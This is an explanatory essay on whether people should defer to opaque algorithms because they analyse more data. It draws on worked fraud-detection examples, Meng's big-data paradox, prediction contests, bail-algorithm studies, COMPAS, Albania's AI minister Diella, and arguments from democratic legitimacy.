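# The "trust the system" argument: should people accept an algorithm's verdict because it analyses more data than they can?

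## What does the "trust the system" argument say, and who makes it?

According to the "trust the system" argument, people should accept an algorithm's decisions even when nobody can follow how it reached them, because an algorithm that analyses far more data than any person can will judge better than people do. Governments use the argument when they automate public services, and some philosophers have defended a version of it for government as a whole. Some critics doubt that the algorithms are as accurate as their promoters believe. Others accept that the algorithms are accurate but object that power over people is rightful only if those people can see how its holders use it.

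A benefits office might buy a model, a program trained on records of past claims, to check new claims for fraud. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, and the office stops the payment when the score passes a threshold it has set. If a woman asks why her payment stopped, the caseworker can tell her only that her claim scored 0.91, because nobody in the office knows what in the claim produced that score.

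A *system* is a program of this kind, which produces predictions or decisions about people. The 0.91 is its score, and the *verdict* is the decision the office acts on, in this case to stop the payment. The same score would lead to the opposite verdict if the office raised its threshold to 0.95.

### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the stopped payment looks like this:

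1. The system analyses far more data than any person could.
2. So it judges more accurately than people do.
3. So people should believe its judgement.
4. So they should act on it.
5. So its verdicts may bind people who do not understand them.

Each "so" relies on an assumption that the previous line doesn't state. More data improves judgement only if it is relevant to the question. The office's records may mostly show which claimants past investigators chose to look at, and a model trained on a million of them will thoroughly learn those investigators' habits.

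Even if the model is more accurate than the caseworkers, a caseworker needs a reason to believe that it is, and another reason to let its general record outweigh what she knows about a particular claim. For example, she may have met the claimant and know that the suspicious second address on the form belongs to a hospital.

Believing a score also doesn't settle what to do about it. Taken at face value, a score of 0.91 means that about nine in ten such claims are fraudulent. No amount of claims data can determine how much it matters that the tenth household, whose claim is legitimate, cannot pay its rent.

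The largest leap in the argument is from step 4 to step 5, which says the verdict binds people. An accountant who lives next door to the claimant might know better than the office does that the claim is false. She may report it, but she has no right to stop the payment. The law gives the office that power, whether or not it knows more than she does. Anyone who argues from step 4 to step 5 therefore has to explain why being right gives a right to decide, or else base that right on something other than the system's accuracy.

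People ordinarily run the five steps together, then offer evidence for one as if it settled another. For example, a trial in which the model outperforms the caseworkers supports step 2, but a critic can accept the first four steps and still reject step 5.

### Why nobody can follow the verdict

A system is *opaque* when people cannot understand how it works. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, traces opacity to three sources, any or all of which might affect the benefits office.

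One is secrecy. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a tool that informs decisions in the United States about whom to detain before trial. The company Northpointe owns the tool and does not disclose how it works. The vendor of the fraud model might likewise refuse to show its code to the office, let alone to claimants.

Another is complexity, because even where an institution publishes everything, the tool may be too large for any one person to understand in full. The legal philosopher John Danaher points out in *The Threat of Algocracy* that programmers rarely write an algorithm from scratch. Teams of them add it to older code, where it interacts with other algorithms, and the useful output comes from the whole combination. Someone with enough time might work out how the parts interact, but it would take an enormous amount of work.

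The remaining source is what the system has learned. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that extracts patterns from training data, rather than writing the rules for sorting cases themselves. These patterns can be too intricate for a human analyst to take in. Lazar describes models that weigh billions of relations among variables, or trillions in the largest cases, and that lack the regularities people rely on to reason about cause and effect. The score need not rise steadily as some factor rises. In the benefits office, each missed appointment might raise a claim's score until the fourth and then lower it. Even if the model were published, a reader could inspect every number in it and still not know why the claim scored 0.91. The training process is little clearer. By Lazar's account, researchers adjust a model's settings until it performs well on their tests, without knowing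 why those settings work.

The difference matters because only inscrutable patterns are closely tied to the argument's first two steps. If the system is better because it finds regularities that people cannot, then some opacity seems to come with the accuracy. Secrecy is defended on other grounds, such as protecting a firm's investment or keeping fraudsters from learning how to avoid detection. A legislature that found those defences weak could end the secrecy by statute, though Danaher warns that strong commercial and governmental interests would resist.

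### Taking advice and deferring

The "trust the system" argument is that a caseworker should defer to the system, accepting its verdict in place of her own. This goes further than taking advice, where she considers the score along with whatever else she knows and may end up disagreeing with it.

Danaher borrows three terms for this from the debate about armed robots. With a human *in the loop*, the model would score a claim only when an officer asked, and the officer would decide whether to stop payment. With a human *on the loop*, the model would score every claim by itself and flag the ones to stop, but an officer could override it. With the human *out of the loop*, the model would stop payments without an officer reviewing them.

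Having an officer in the loop does not settle whether she defers to the system, however. Danaher observes that where a system relies on factors too complex for people to understand, the humans who supervise it may be unable to second-guess it. His example is the "chaotic storage" that Amazon uses in some of its warehouses. The algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated goods sit side by side. Workers know what the arrangement is for, but they need the algorithm to find the items in an order and plot a route to them.

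The benefits officer may be in the same position. She knows that the model is used to detect fraud and she can press a button to override it, but she has no information to weigh against its score of 0.91. If she never overrides the model, the office is deferring to it, however its procedures describe the score.

### Who has argued this way

The argument took its modern form during the enthusiasm for "big data", roughly from 2008 to 2013. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlation and do without theories. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier were more careful in their book *Big Data* (2013). They urged readers to accept, in many matters, knowing what is true without knowing why, but warned against punishing people for what they are predicted to do. This writing was mainly about science and business, but importantly,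 it treated the lack of an explanation as tolerable.

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Danaher quotes, argued in 2012 that automation protects minorities by leaving less room for officials' discretion and intuition. He suggested that some of the unease about automation might come from a majority used to officials who are biased in its favour. Danaher does not endorse this argument, because programmers can carry their own biases into the code, but he thinks careful designers might filter some of them out. Although his paper is a critique, he accepts much of the case for deference. Tax agencies are short of staff, and their officers miss connections between separate pools of financial data that an algorithm would find. He writes that deferring will often be sensible when the aim is a better outcome.

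A stricter version in moral philosophy treats using the best available method as a duty. It holds that governments owe the people they govern the best decisions their abilities and resources allow, which includes choosing a good method as well as applying it carefully. On this view, politicians and policymakers must adopt a provably better way of deciding where one exists, unless there is an overriding reason not to. The argument rests partly on the political philosopher Jason Brennan's "competence principle", which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property through incompetent decisions. It also draws on psychology, arguing that human judges tire, give too much weight to first impressions and let their feelings about a thing affect their estimate of its risks, while a program does none of this.

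The duty arises only once engineers have built a system that is both accurate and ethically sound. It requires officials to consult the system and take its suggestions seriously, but not to hand over the decision. Of the five steps, it goes only as far as a weak form of step 4.

The word "provably" is also a problem, because proving that a system governs better requires agreement on what counts as a better outcome, and in politics people often disagree about that. Closer ties with a hostile state may look like peace to one party and the betrayal of an ally to another. A loss that is hard to measure may still be a loss, so it doesn't help to reply that if nobody can tell whether the system chose the best option, nobody can tell that it did harm either. And if nobody can tell the outcomes apart, nobody has the proof that was supposed to create the duty. The duty is most plausible where people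 already agree on the goal and can check the results, which is more likely in fraud detection than in foreign policy.

Some versions of the argument are bolder. In *Wired* in 2017, Joshua Davis half-jokingly proposed an AI president, arguing that it would have read decades of reports on Saddam Hussein and decided not to invade Iraq. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference is a similar but serious recommendation about a future superintelligence.

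### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include Diella, an AI system with the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement, the process by which the state buys goods and works. Rama promised that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would deliver tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, the system was to award all public tenders as well as manage them, and the government gave no details of human oversight.

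Diella had begun that January as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services. A week after the announcement, parliament watched a recording in which an avatar in traditional dress said it had no ambitions or personal interests.

Rama's version of the argument hardly relies on data. He supported step 2 by appealing to impartiality, arguing that a program has no motives, with no relatives to employ and no use for money. The weakness of this argument is that people with motives build the program, supply its data and choose its criteria.

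Albanian prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), they suspect its managers of taking bribes to rig tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The agency's director is among those charged. Nothing so far indicates that anyone misused Diella itself, and there may have been little to misuse. In September 2026 the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development and that its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications.

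Meanwhile, 39 opposition deputies had asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister, including the one that made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and gave its reasons a month later. It held that the provisions addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule of the kind it could review. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court also said that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the Council of Ministers. The court added that no technological system can create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to state bodies, and that institutions using one must keep human oversight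 and be able to suspend it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

Rama has since changed his position too. On 17 November 2026 he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on tenders. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he conceded the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to the first idea. He said anyone with concerns could check it by hand, and he expected that for a time losing bidders would want to go through every page. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes the plans he presented that day, in which AI analyses risk and prepares documents. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into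 procurement as the autumn of next year, probably 2027.

Diella therefore provides no evidence yet on whether a system would judge tenders better than officials do. The government started at step 5, with binding awards from a machine, but within fourteen months it had moved back to something closer to advice that losing bidders may inspect.

### The reply from democratic legitimacy

The main counterargument can grant that the system is accurate. It concerns *legitimacy*, which makes an exercise of power over people rightful and not merely useful, and it holds that good results alone do not secure legitimacy. Danaher makes this argument about what he calls *algocracy*, government organised by algorithms that structure and limit what people can do within it. He argues that legitimate procedures for public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance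 on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for both. Citizens must be able to examine the factors that lead a system to its outcomes, he holds, as well as know that those outcomes tend to be good. Lazar adds that those who hold power must have the right to use it and must use it in the right way, and that members of the community must be able to determine whether both conditions hold, a demand known as the publicity requirement. On this account, the woman at the benefits office has a complaint even if her claim was fraudulent and the model was right about it.

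## Does analysing more data make a verdict more accurate?

The strongest support for moving from step 1 (more data) to step 2 (better judgement) is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that if looking at some evidence takes no money or effort, a rational person never expects to do worse by looking at it before making a decision. However, large datasets about people often fail to meet the theorem's conditions.

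### Good's theorem

Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor could estimate a horse's chance of winning solely from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. On the theory of probability that Ayer was criticising, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it's unclear why she should prefer the second. Good answered that she can expect to make better bets with the second estimate.

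For example, suppose a caseworker at the benefits office has 100 doubtful claims and knows that 40 are fraudulent, but not which ones. She counts each fraudulent claim she pays as a loss of 5, and each legitimate claim she stops as a loss of 10, because a family may miss its rent. If she has to treat all the claims alike, paying them all gives a loss of 200 and stopping them all gives a loss of 600, so she pays them all.

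Now suppose she can check the address on every form at no cost. Of the 40 fraudulent claims, 36 fail the check, and so do 6 of the 60 legitimate ones. She stops the claims that fail and pays the rest. She wrongly stops 6 legitimate claims, for a loss of 60, and wrongly pays 4 fraudulent ones, for a loss of 20. Her total loss falls from 200 to 80.

The general proof works in the same way. For each possible result of the check, the caseworker picks whichever act has the highest expected value given that result. She could also ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway, which is worth exactly as much as deciding without the evidence. Choosing the best act for each result must therefore be at least as good, and it is better if some possible result would change her mind. If V(j, k) is the value of act j when the result is k, multiplied by the probability of k, then

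Σₖ maxⱼ V(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ V(j, k)

The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing straight away.

The proof assumes that gathering the evidence takes no money, time or effort and doesn't alter the facts on which the decision depends. It also assumes that the decider revises her probabilities correctly and then chooses by her own goals. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. But *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion plainly false without the conditions.

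Revising probabilities correctly is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that 30 of the 60 legitimate claims fail the address check, because many claimants are staying with relatives, but the caseworker still believes that only 6 do. She stops every claim that fails, as before, and loses 300 on the legitimate claims and 20 on the fraudulent ones she pays. The total of 320 is more than the 200 she would have lost without the check. If she had known how often honest claimants fail it, she would have ignored it.

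Her goals matter too. A vendor whose program aims only to recover money would weigh the two kinds of mistake differently, and might use the same address check in a way she would consider harmful.

Even when all the conditions hold, Good's theorem compares a decision-maker who has some evidence with the same decision-maker without it, whereas the "trust the system" argument compares two decision-makers who have different evidence. The fraud model has data on a million past claims, while the caseworker has met the claimant. The theorem gives her a reason to take the model's score as advice and combine it with what she knows, but not to set her own evidence aside.

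### How a large sample can be worth very little

People easily misread a dataset when they don't know how the records got into it. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) worked out how much the way records enter a dataset affects the accuracy of the simplest kind of estimate, the average of a sample.

Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 10 per cent are fraudulent. Its investigators open 20,000 files, picking the ones that look suspicious, and find fraud in 3,000 of them. That is 15 per cent, so anyone who took the opened files as typical would overestimate the fraud rate by five percentage points. Meng's identity breaks this error into three factors:

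error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. It is 0.2 in this case, so the middle factor is √(0.8/0.2), or 2. As the sample approaches the whole population, this factor falls to zero.

The last factor, σ, is the quantity's standard deviation across the population, which measures how much the claims differ. If they were all alike, one file would be enough. For a yes-or-no quantity such as fraud, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true share, so here σ is 0.3.

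Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*, meaning the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the quantity of interest. Here it is positive because investigators opened 30 per cent of the fraudulent files but only 19 per cent of the legitimate ones. Its value is about 0.083, and 0.083 × 2 × 0.3 gives the error of 0.05.

The identity holds exactly for any sample whose recorded values are correct. It follows because the error equals the covariance between sample membership and the quantity, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of sample membership is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this product by f gives the formula.

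It is then possible to calculate how large a random sample would be equally accurate. A random sample of n people, if it is a small part of the population, has an average squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error and solving for n gives the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²

For the office, this is 0.25 ÷ 0.0069, or 36. The investigators' 20,000 files give an estimate of the overall fraud rate no more accurate than 36 files chosen at random would.

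Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. His very rough guess was that all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together reached up to 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Using a large election survey, he estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and responding at about −0.005. This would arise if 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters answered the polls and 1.05 per cent of everyone else did. With f at 0.01, f/(1 − f) is about 0.0101, and dividing that by 0.005² gives an effective sample size of about 400.

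A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Treating the polls' 2.3 million responses as a random sample would have given a margin of 0.06 points. Even if the difference in response rates had been ten times smaller, the polls would have been only as accurate as a random sample of 40,000, less than 2 per cent of the number of responses.

Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps the correlation ρ at around 1/√N in a population of N people, which is less than 0.0001 for the American electorate. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ can be larger. Collecting more responses in the same way then narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

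Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Meng finds that weighting often reduces the error but doesn't bring ρ down to the level of a random sample, because nobody knows exactly how likely each person was to respond. An analyst also can't estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it has no data on the people who were left out. She needs an outside source of the truth to detect the problem.

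### The vaccination surveys

In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted the COVID-19 vaccine doses that states administered, while three surveys asked American adults whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the official count.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
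|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the official figure. In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The official count may have been slightly off, but even with a 5 per cent error, the Facebook estimate would still be at least 14 points too high.

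The difference came mostly from how the surveys found people. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses, and gave a tablet and internet access to people who had neither. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users, and its weighting ignored education and race. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and those people were less likely to be vaccinated. The weighting can't be the whole explanation, because the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still far off.

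The large surveys were also unreliable for comparisons. A constant bias would have cancelled out, but theirs grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so they exaggerated the trend. In March, their rankings of the states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official ranking, although the agreement was much better by May.

### Predicting what will happen to one family

Meng's identity is about averages, whereas the benefits office needs a verdict on one claim. An unrepresentative sample can distort both, because a model trained on files in which 15 per cent of claims are fraudulent will tend to give scores that are too high when the office applies it to everyone. But even with good data, individual cases are hard to predict.

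*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used data from a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000, with interviews, psychological tests and home visits. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half the families, they also released six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Researchers had to predict the same outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using machine learning.

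The organisers scored the entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, the large errors were for the families who were evicted.

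A model with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose 5 per cent of families face eviction, and a model can pick out a tenth of families whose risk is 15 per cent. Its R² would be only about 0.02, but a charity with money to help a tenth of families would reach three times as many facing eviction by using the model's list as by choosing at random. But an official who treated everyone on the list as about to be evicted would be wrong about 85 per cent of them. A low R² also doesn't show that caseworkers would predict any better.

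Six outcomes are very few, and the teams may have missed a better method. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes from over 15,000 variables, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

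Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But complex models rarely did much better than simple ones. When the researchers compared each selected model with a regression on a single variable, the median gain was 0.01. Height was one of the exceptions, with a gain of 0.29, but a regression on two variables, sex and height at age 9, did as well as the best of the thousands of models.

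These studies tested predictions six years ahead. Social services often use models to predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier, and they tend to have records on many more people. But they know less about each person, and they have to apply their models to later years, when the old patterns may have changed.

### Would millions of records and newer models do better?

A few thousand families is a small dataset by the standards of machine learning, so these tests may not show what much larger datasets can do. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 contest in which 147 researchers used data from 2020 and earlier to predict which Dutch residents, aged 18 to 45 in 2020, had a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers of income, work, housing and family ties,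 with about 4 million people to train on. The others used a survey in which only 987 people had known outcomes for training.

The organisers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Part of this gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample. After a correction for that, the survey model scored 0.63, too close to 0.59 to be clearly better. But when both models made predictions for the same people, the register model made larger errors, despite learning from about 4,000 times as many people.

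The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A model using only the answers to that question scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries did not beat it. The registers contained nothing equivalent. More records did help the register model, which scored only 0.50 when the researchers cut its training data to the size of the survey's, but beyond about 100,000 people they added little.

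The result still partly supports using rich data, since the best models in both groups scored about three times as high as a basic model using age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model also raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for the people who could be linked across the two sources.

More advanced methods did no better in this contest. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, scored 0.57 after training on sequences of life events. A language model adapted to descriptions of people's lives also scored 0.57. Both scored slightly lower than an established method that combines many decision trees.

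Those entries date from 2024, and newer models may get more out of the same records. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues turned registry data on 6 million Dutch people into written summaries to train a language model on. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with 24 billion parameters to survey data. They suggest that older methods may have lost accuracy by ignoring the order of events in people's lives. A model that used this order well could improve on the 2024 results, though with registers alone it would still have to infer people's intentions from records of their jobs and homes.

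Chance limits how accurate any model can be. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even a model given the first three would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey sample, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The actual models scored well below this, so better data and methods could improve them, unless other kinds of luck account for the gap.

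### Which extra data would help the benefits office

Adding another million files that investigators picked out as suspicious is a poor way to make the office's fraud model more accurate. The files might help the model learn finer patterns among suspicious claims, but they wouldn't show how often ordinary claims are fraudulent. The office would become more confident in an estimate that was still wrong.

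New kinds of information are more promising, if they bear directly on the question. In the Dutch contest, the question about intentions provided such information. In the benefits office, it might be a hospital's confirmation that a claimant is a patient there, which would explain the second address on her form. Another hundred variables that repeat what the office already knows would probably add as little as most of the 15,000 did in the American study.

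Size does help when a dataset covers nearly everyone. Meng compares a register covering 80 per cent of a population with a survey of 1 per cent that has a 60 per cent response rate. The register gives the more accurate average unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the register covers only half the population, that limit falls to about 13 times.

The office has a form from every claimant, but to train a fraud model it also needs to know which claims were fraudulent, and it knows that only for the claims it has investigated. A random audit would therefore be useful even if it were small. If investigators picked 400 files at random and checked each one thoroughly, their estimate of the fraud rate would usually be within three percentage points of the truth, whereas the estimate from the 20,000 files they chose themselves is off by five. They could also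 compare the model's scores with their findings to learn how often it is wrong about claims that nobody had thought suspicious.

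## Do algorithms judge better than people, and how can anyone tell?

A model that predicts poorly may still predict better than the caseworker it replaces, so step 2 of the argument also depends on how well people judge the same cases. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. The comparison is harder for decisions such as bail or benefits, because the decision often keeps anyone from learning whether it was right.

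### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone enters the facts into a fixed formula, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. Decades later, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 comparisons of the two methods and found that the formula almost always equalled or beat the expert.

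*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies of human health and behaviour, found that formulas had a modest advantage over human judgement and were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and in most of the others the two did about equally well.

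These results support step 2, but not the reason given for it. Many of the formulas used only a few facts, and the experts often had the same facts or more. People are good at gathering information about a case but worse at combining it, since they may give the same fact a different weight from one day to the next. A short formula weights each fact the same way every time, and anyone can follow it.

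### Outcomes that nobody observes

To compare a judge with a formula, a researcher needs to know how each case turned out. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. If the defendant goes home, the court later learns whether he missed a hearing or police arrested him again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. The labels are the recorded outcomes, and earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

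Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, but a judge learns that 40 of them have recently threatened someone, which the court's database doesn't record. She jails those 40, of whom 20 would have reoffended. She releases the other 60, and 6 of them reoffend. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate a 10 per cent risk for anyone with this record. If the court followed the model and released all 100, it would expect 10 to reoffend, but 26 would.

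*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses Y for the outcome, X for the recorded facts, and D = 1 for a human decision that allowed the outcome to occur. The court needs P(Y | X), but the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1). The two are equal only if, among people with the same recorded facts, the judge's decisions are unrelated to the risk.

### Judges against algorithms

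Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, dealt with this problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. Because the algorithm only jails people whom the lenient judge released, the researchers don't have to guess at missing outcomes.

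In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because the simulated court frees some people whom real judges had jailed, so the results depend on an estimate of what those people would have done.

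Judges might also have had goals that the algorithm ignored, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial disparities. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities.

Courts usually give the judge an algorithm's score and let her overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

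For each judge, the researchers compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested with the share there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. This kept judges from looking less accurate just because they were more lenient. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, the researchers took all the defendants below a given risk score and looked at how misconduct varied with the share of them each judge released. They then extended that trend to a judge who would release them all. Many judges released nearly all of them, so the extrapolation was fairly short.

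On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for apparently similar defendants, but seem to have made better use of facts that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

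These results depend heavily on the extrapolation. When Angelova and colleagues instead assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

The judges also had little chance to learn anything first-hand. They generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A caseworker who has met the claimant may have more to add. The algorithm was a points system that the judges could work through by hand, yet it predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The study therefore gives most of these judges a reason to defer to this algorithm, but it doesn't support preferring one they can't follow.

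Whether an algorithm beats a judge evidently depends on the algorithm and the judge, since a trial in Wisconsin had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk tool's recommendation. This made the two groups of defendants comparable, although outcomes for people who got cash bail were still partly missing. The judge went against the tool in just over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone generally did worse than the judge.

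### Amateurs against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested COMPAS, the proprietary risk tool that a defendant had challenged in court over its use in sentencing. They recruited 400 people online with no presumed expertise in criminal justice, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked them to predict who would reoffend within two years.

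Individually, the participants were right about 62 per cent of the time. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that pooling their answers raised the figure to 67 per cent, which was not statistically different from COMPAS's 65.2 per cent. The participants saw seven features of each defendant, compared with 137 for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two features did nearly as well as COMPAS.

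They avoided the selective labels problem by using only defendants whose later conduct was on record. The comparison is fair because people and software judged the same cases, but it can't show how accurately either would judge the defendants whom judges kept in jail.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But they suspected that the original design had helped the participants. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges seldom find out so quickly, if at all. Also, 48 per cent of the defendants reoffended, so participants who guessed that about half would reoffend were nearly right.

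Police rearrested only 11 per cent of the defendants for violent crime. In predicting who would be rearrested, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, while participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it. Participants overestimated the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare these rearrests were.

However, predicting that nobody will reoffend also scores 89 per cent. A better test is whether the software can rank people by risk. In another dataset, 9 per cent of people returned to prison, and participants saw 15 facts about each person. The half they ranked as riskiest included 58 per cent of those who returned, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74 per cent of them when the established tool did the ranking, and 80 per cent with a statistical model that the researchers built.

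The additional facts improved the model's ranking but barely improved the participants'. This is better evidence than the older comparisons that more data leads to better judgement, although "more data" here means 15 facts about each person instead of 5.

### Two recent tests in medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, describes a test in which each case begins with a short summary. The doctor or system then asks for more details and orders tests, and a separate model reveals a finding only when asked.

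Microsoft's diagnostic AI correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36.1 per cent. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

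These gaps are much larger than those Grove and colleagues found. But UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, and that the study tested neither. Most of the advantage came from the underlying language model, since GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9 per cent on the journal's cases without the simulated panel.

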